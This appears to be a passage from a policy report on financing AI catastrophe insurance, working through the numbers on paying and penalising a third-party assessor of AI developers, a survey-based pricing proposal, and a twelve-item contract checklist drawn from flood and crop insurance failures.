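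Making the assessor pay part of the loss could change this. The amount at stake would have to be:

$9 million ÷ 0.3% = $3 billion

The $3 billion is 15 percent of the $20 billion. It depends only on what the careful work costs and how much that work reduces the risk, so for a $100 billion disaster the assessor would still need $3 billion at stake, or 3 percent.

The assessor would not accept this for $15 million a year. Even with careful work, it would need at least $33 million to cover its $12 million in costs and its $21 million expected share of the loss. Its investors would also want a return for putting $3 billion at risk. If they wanted more than 1.7 percent a year beyond expected losses, that return would cost more than the $51 million net benefit of careful work. The program would then be worth its cost only if the government also highly valued passing on some of the risk.

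Insurers quoted Trout a much higher price, 6 to 10 percent a year. That price includes expected losses, though, and a small first layer is more likely to pay out than a share of a $20 billion loss.

### When the assessor can lose only $500 million

If a cap, or the assessor's own bankruptcy, limits its loss to $500 million, careful work returns only:

0.3% × $500 million = $1.5 million

The assessor would still be $7.5 million better off doing the cursory job. The table shows who would benefit from careful work if the program copied the nuclear layers.

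| Who pays | Part of a $20 billion loss | Yearly saving from careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $1.5 million |
| Developers together | $13 billion | $39 million |
| Government | $6.5 billion | $19.5 million |

The developers as a group would gain far more than the $9 million cost, which supports having them own a mutual insurer that hires the assessor. But if five developers split the gain equally, each would get only $7.8 million, so none would pay for the work alone. Each would also prefer strict inspections of its rivals and lenient inspections of itself.

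Making private insurers bear the first $500 million of losses could still encourage care if inspections also prevented smaller accidents. Inspections would have to cut the yearly chance of losing that amount by 1.8 percentage points, for example from 6 percent to 4.2 percent. A private first layer therefore makes more sense for accidents that insurers expect every decade or two than for a catastrophe that may never happen.

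### Other ways to pay for careful work

The simplest alternative is to pay the assessor another $9 million for the extra inspections. The government would save more than it spent as long as the work achieved more than 15 percent of the expected reduction in risk. But specialists' time is easier to measure than the quality of their work. An assessor could bill for $9 million of inspections, do $3 million worth and keep the rest. It could also run tests that are easy to document but unlikely to find anything. FEMA pays for engineers and lawyers in a similar way and has to review every bill.

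Deferred fees would do very little by themselves. Suppose the government held back the entire $15 million each year for ten years and kept the accumulated $150 million if a catastrophe occurred. Careful work would then be worth only:

0.3% × $150 million = $450,000

The government would have to hold back 200 years of fees to reach $3 billion, and the assessor needs most of its fee to pay salaries. If the assessor could defer only its $3 million annual profit from careful work, ten years of deferrals would total $30 million, and careful work would protect an expected value of just $90,000 of that a year.

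A third option is to repeat inspections and penalize careless work without waiting for a disaster. If a careless assessor had a 20 percent chance of being caught each year, the penalty would have to be:

$9 million ÷ 20% = $45 million

This is much less than $3 billion because the government is far more likely to catch careless work than to see a catastrophe. But $45 million is still three years of fees, and a small firm might go bankrupt instead of paying. The government would need to make the firm post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that a regulator can claim.

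Agencies may also fail to impose the penalties they threaten. In the early 2000s, RMA imposed fewer than half of the penalties its own staff requested. If an AI agency did the same, the penalty would have to be about $93 million. Even if the agency imposed every penalty, it might penalize some careful assessors mistakenly. If they had a 5 percent chance of a penalty each year, careful work would reduce the chance by only 15 percentage points. The penalty would then have to be $60 million, and its expected cost to a careful assessor would be $3 million a year, which is the assessor's entire profit.

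Combining the methods reduces the penalty required. Suppose officials can verify $6 million of the extra work by checking that specialists were on site and that specified tests took place. The government pays for this work separately and withholds payment for anything missing. The assessor can then save only the other $3 million by skipping work that these checks don't cover. With the same 20 percent chance of detection, the required penalty falls to $15 million, or one year's basic fee. Deferred fees can cover it because the penalty no longer depends on a catastrophe.

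Repeat inspections would still miss any danger that neither inspector knew to look for. They also need an independent second team, which would be hard to find while so few people have the necessary skills.

### Setting the price by survey

The government could also set the price itself. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a mandatory federal program in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each in regular surveys. Developers would pay the government directly, without insurers in between.

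This would create a strong incentive if the survey results reflected better safeguards. In the worked example, a fee equal to the expected loss would fall from $200 million at 1.0 percent to $140 million at 0.7 percent. The developers would save $60 million by fixing their problems, without anyone having to hold $3 billion of insurance capital.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 15 percent will choose "above 1 percent" and 30 percent do, that answer earns a reward. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they believe enough others will too.

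Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee. But the developer would then have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks. Trout therefore wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers, and also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. Some tests of the method have been encouraging, but Trout says more are needed.

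The main weakness is that honest experts can still be wrong. The survey rewards them for what they believe, not for examining a developer's safeguards, and most would have seen much less evidence than an assessor working inside the company. Trout's sample question is also about a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey covered each developer separately, a careful developer would pay the same fee as a careless one that used the same computing power. Trout criticizes federal nuclear fees for a similar flaw. They depended on a reactor's maximum power output and gave operators little reason to run it more safely.

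The program could combine hired assessors with expert surveys. Assessors could inspect the developers and give their evidence to a smaller group of experts with permission to see it, and the government could use the experts' estimates to set the price. Assessors would then have no reason to exaggerate a risk to earn a larger fee. This resembles flood insurance, where FEMA sets the price and private companies collect the facts. The government would still have to check that the assessors had collected the evidence properly.

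### Checklist for a draft contract

Each question below comes from a failure in flood or crop insurance.

1. Does the assessor earn more when the premium is higher? WYO companies do, even when the work stays the same. A fixed price for defined work would avoid this.
2. Can the government audit the assessor's costs from the first year? FEMA still bases flood pay on other kinds of insurance, partly because it doesn't trust the companies' cost reports.
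3. Can the government reduce the pay later? A 2014 law makes RMA return any savings from a new crop contract to the companies.
4. How much of the next $1 million of losses would the assessor pay, after every cap, band and private reinsurance contract? A crop insurer with a 20 percent share can pay less than 2 percent. If the program relies on a loss share, the contract should stop the assessor from reinsuring it.
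5. Must the assessor explain which developers it considers risky, and why? Crop insurers passed on policies they expected to do badly, but RMA didn't use those choices to correct its prices.
6. Does the assessor, or another company in its group, sell private cover to the same developer? After Hurricane Katrina, companies that sold both wind and flood policies could save their own money by blaming the water.
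7. Will the government see the specialists' original findings and every later change? After Hurricane Sandy, a manager who had never visited a house reversed an engineer's conclusion, and the owners found out by chance.
8. Can the assessor lose money for being wrong in either direction? FEMA could penalize companies for overpaying Sandy claims but not for underpaying them. An AI assessor should be answerable for rejecting a safe developer as well as for approving a dangerous one.
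9. Who chooses which assessments to repeat, and who pays for the repeats? FEMA required regular audits of every flood company but had them for only 5 of 94 in fiscal 2005–2006. The contract should set aside money for a random selection.
10. Will the penalty rules be in force before the first assessment? Congress gave RMA stronger powers in 2000, but the agency didn't issue the regulations for them until December 2008.
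11. Can the government inspect subcontractors directly? One vendor with inadequate financial controls kept the accounts of 39 flood companies.
12. Who would take over if the government dismissed the assessor? FEMA avoided demanding detailed cost records because it feared that companies would leave. A second firm and a small government team would make a threat of dismissal more believable.
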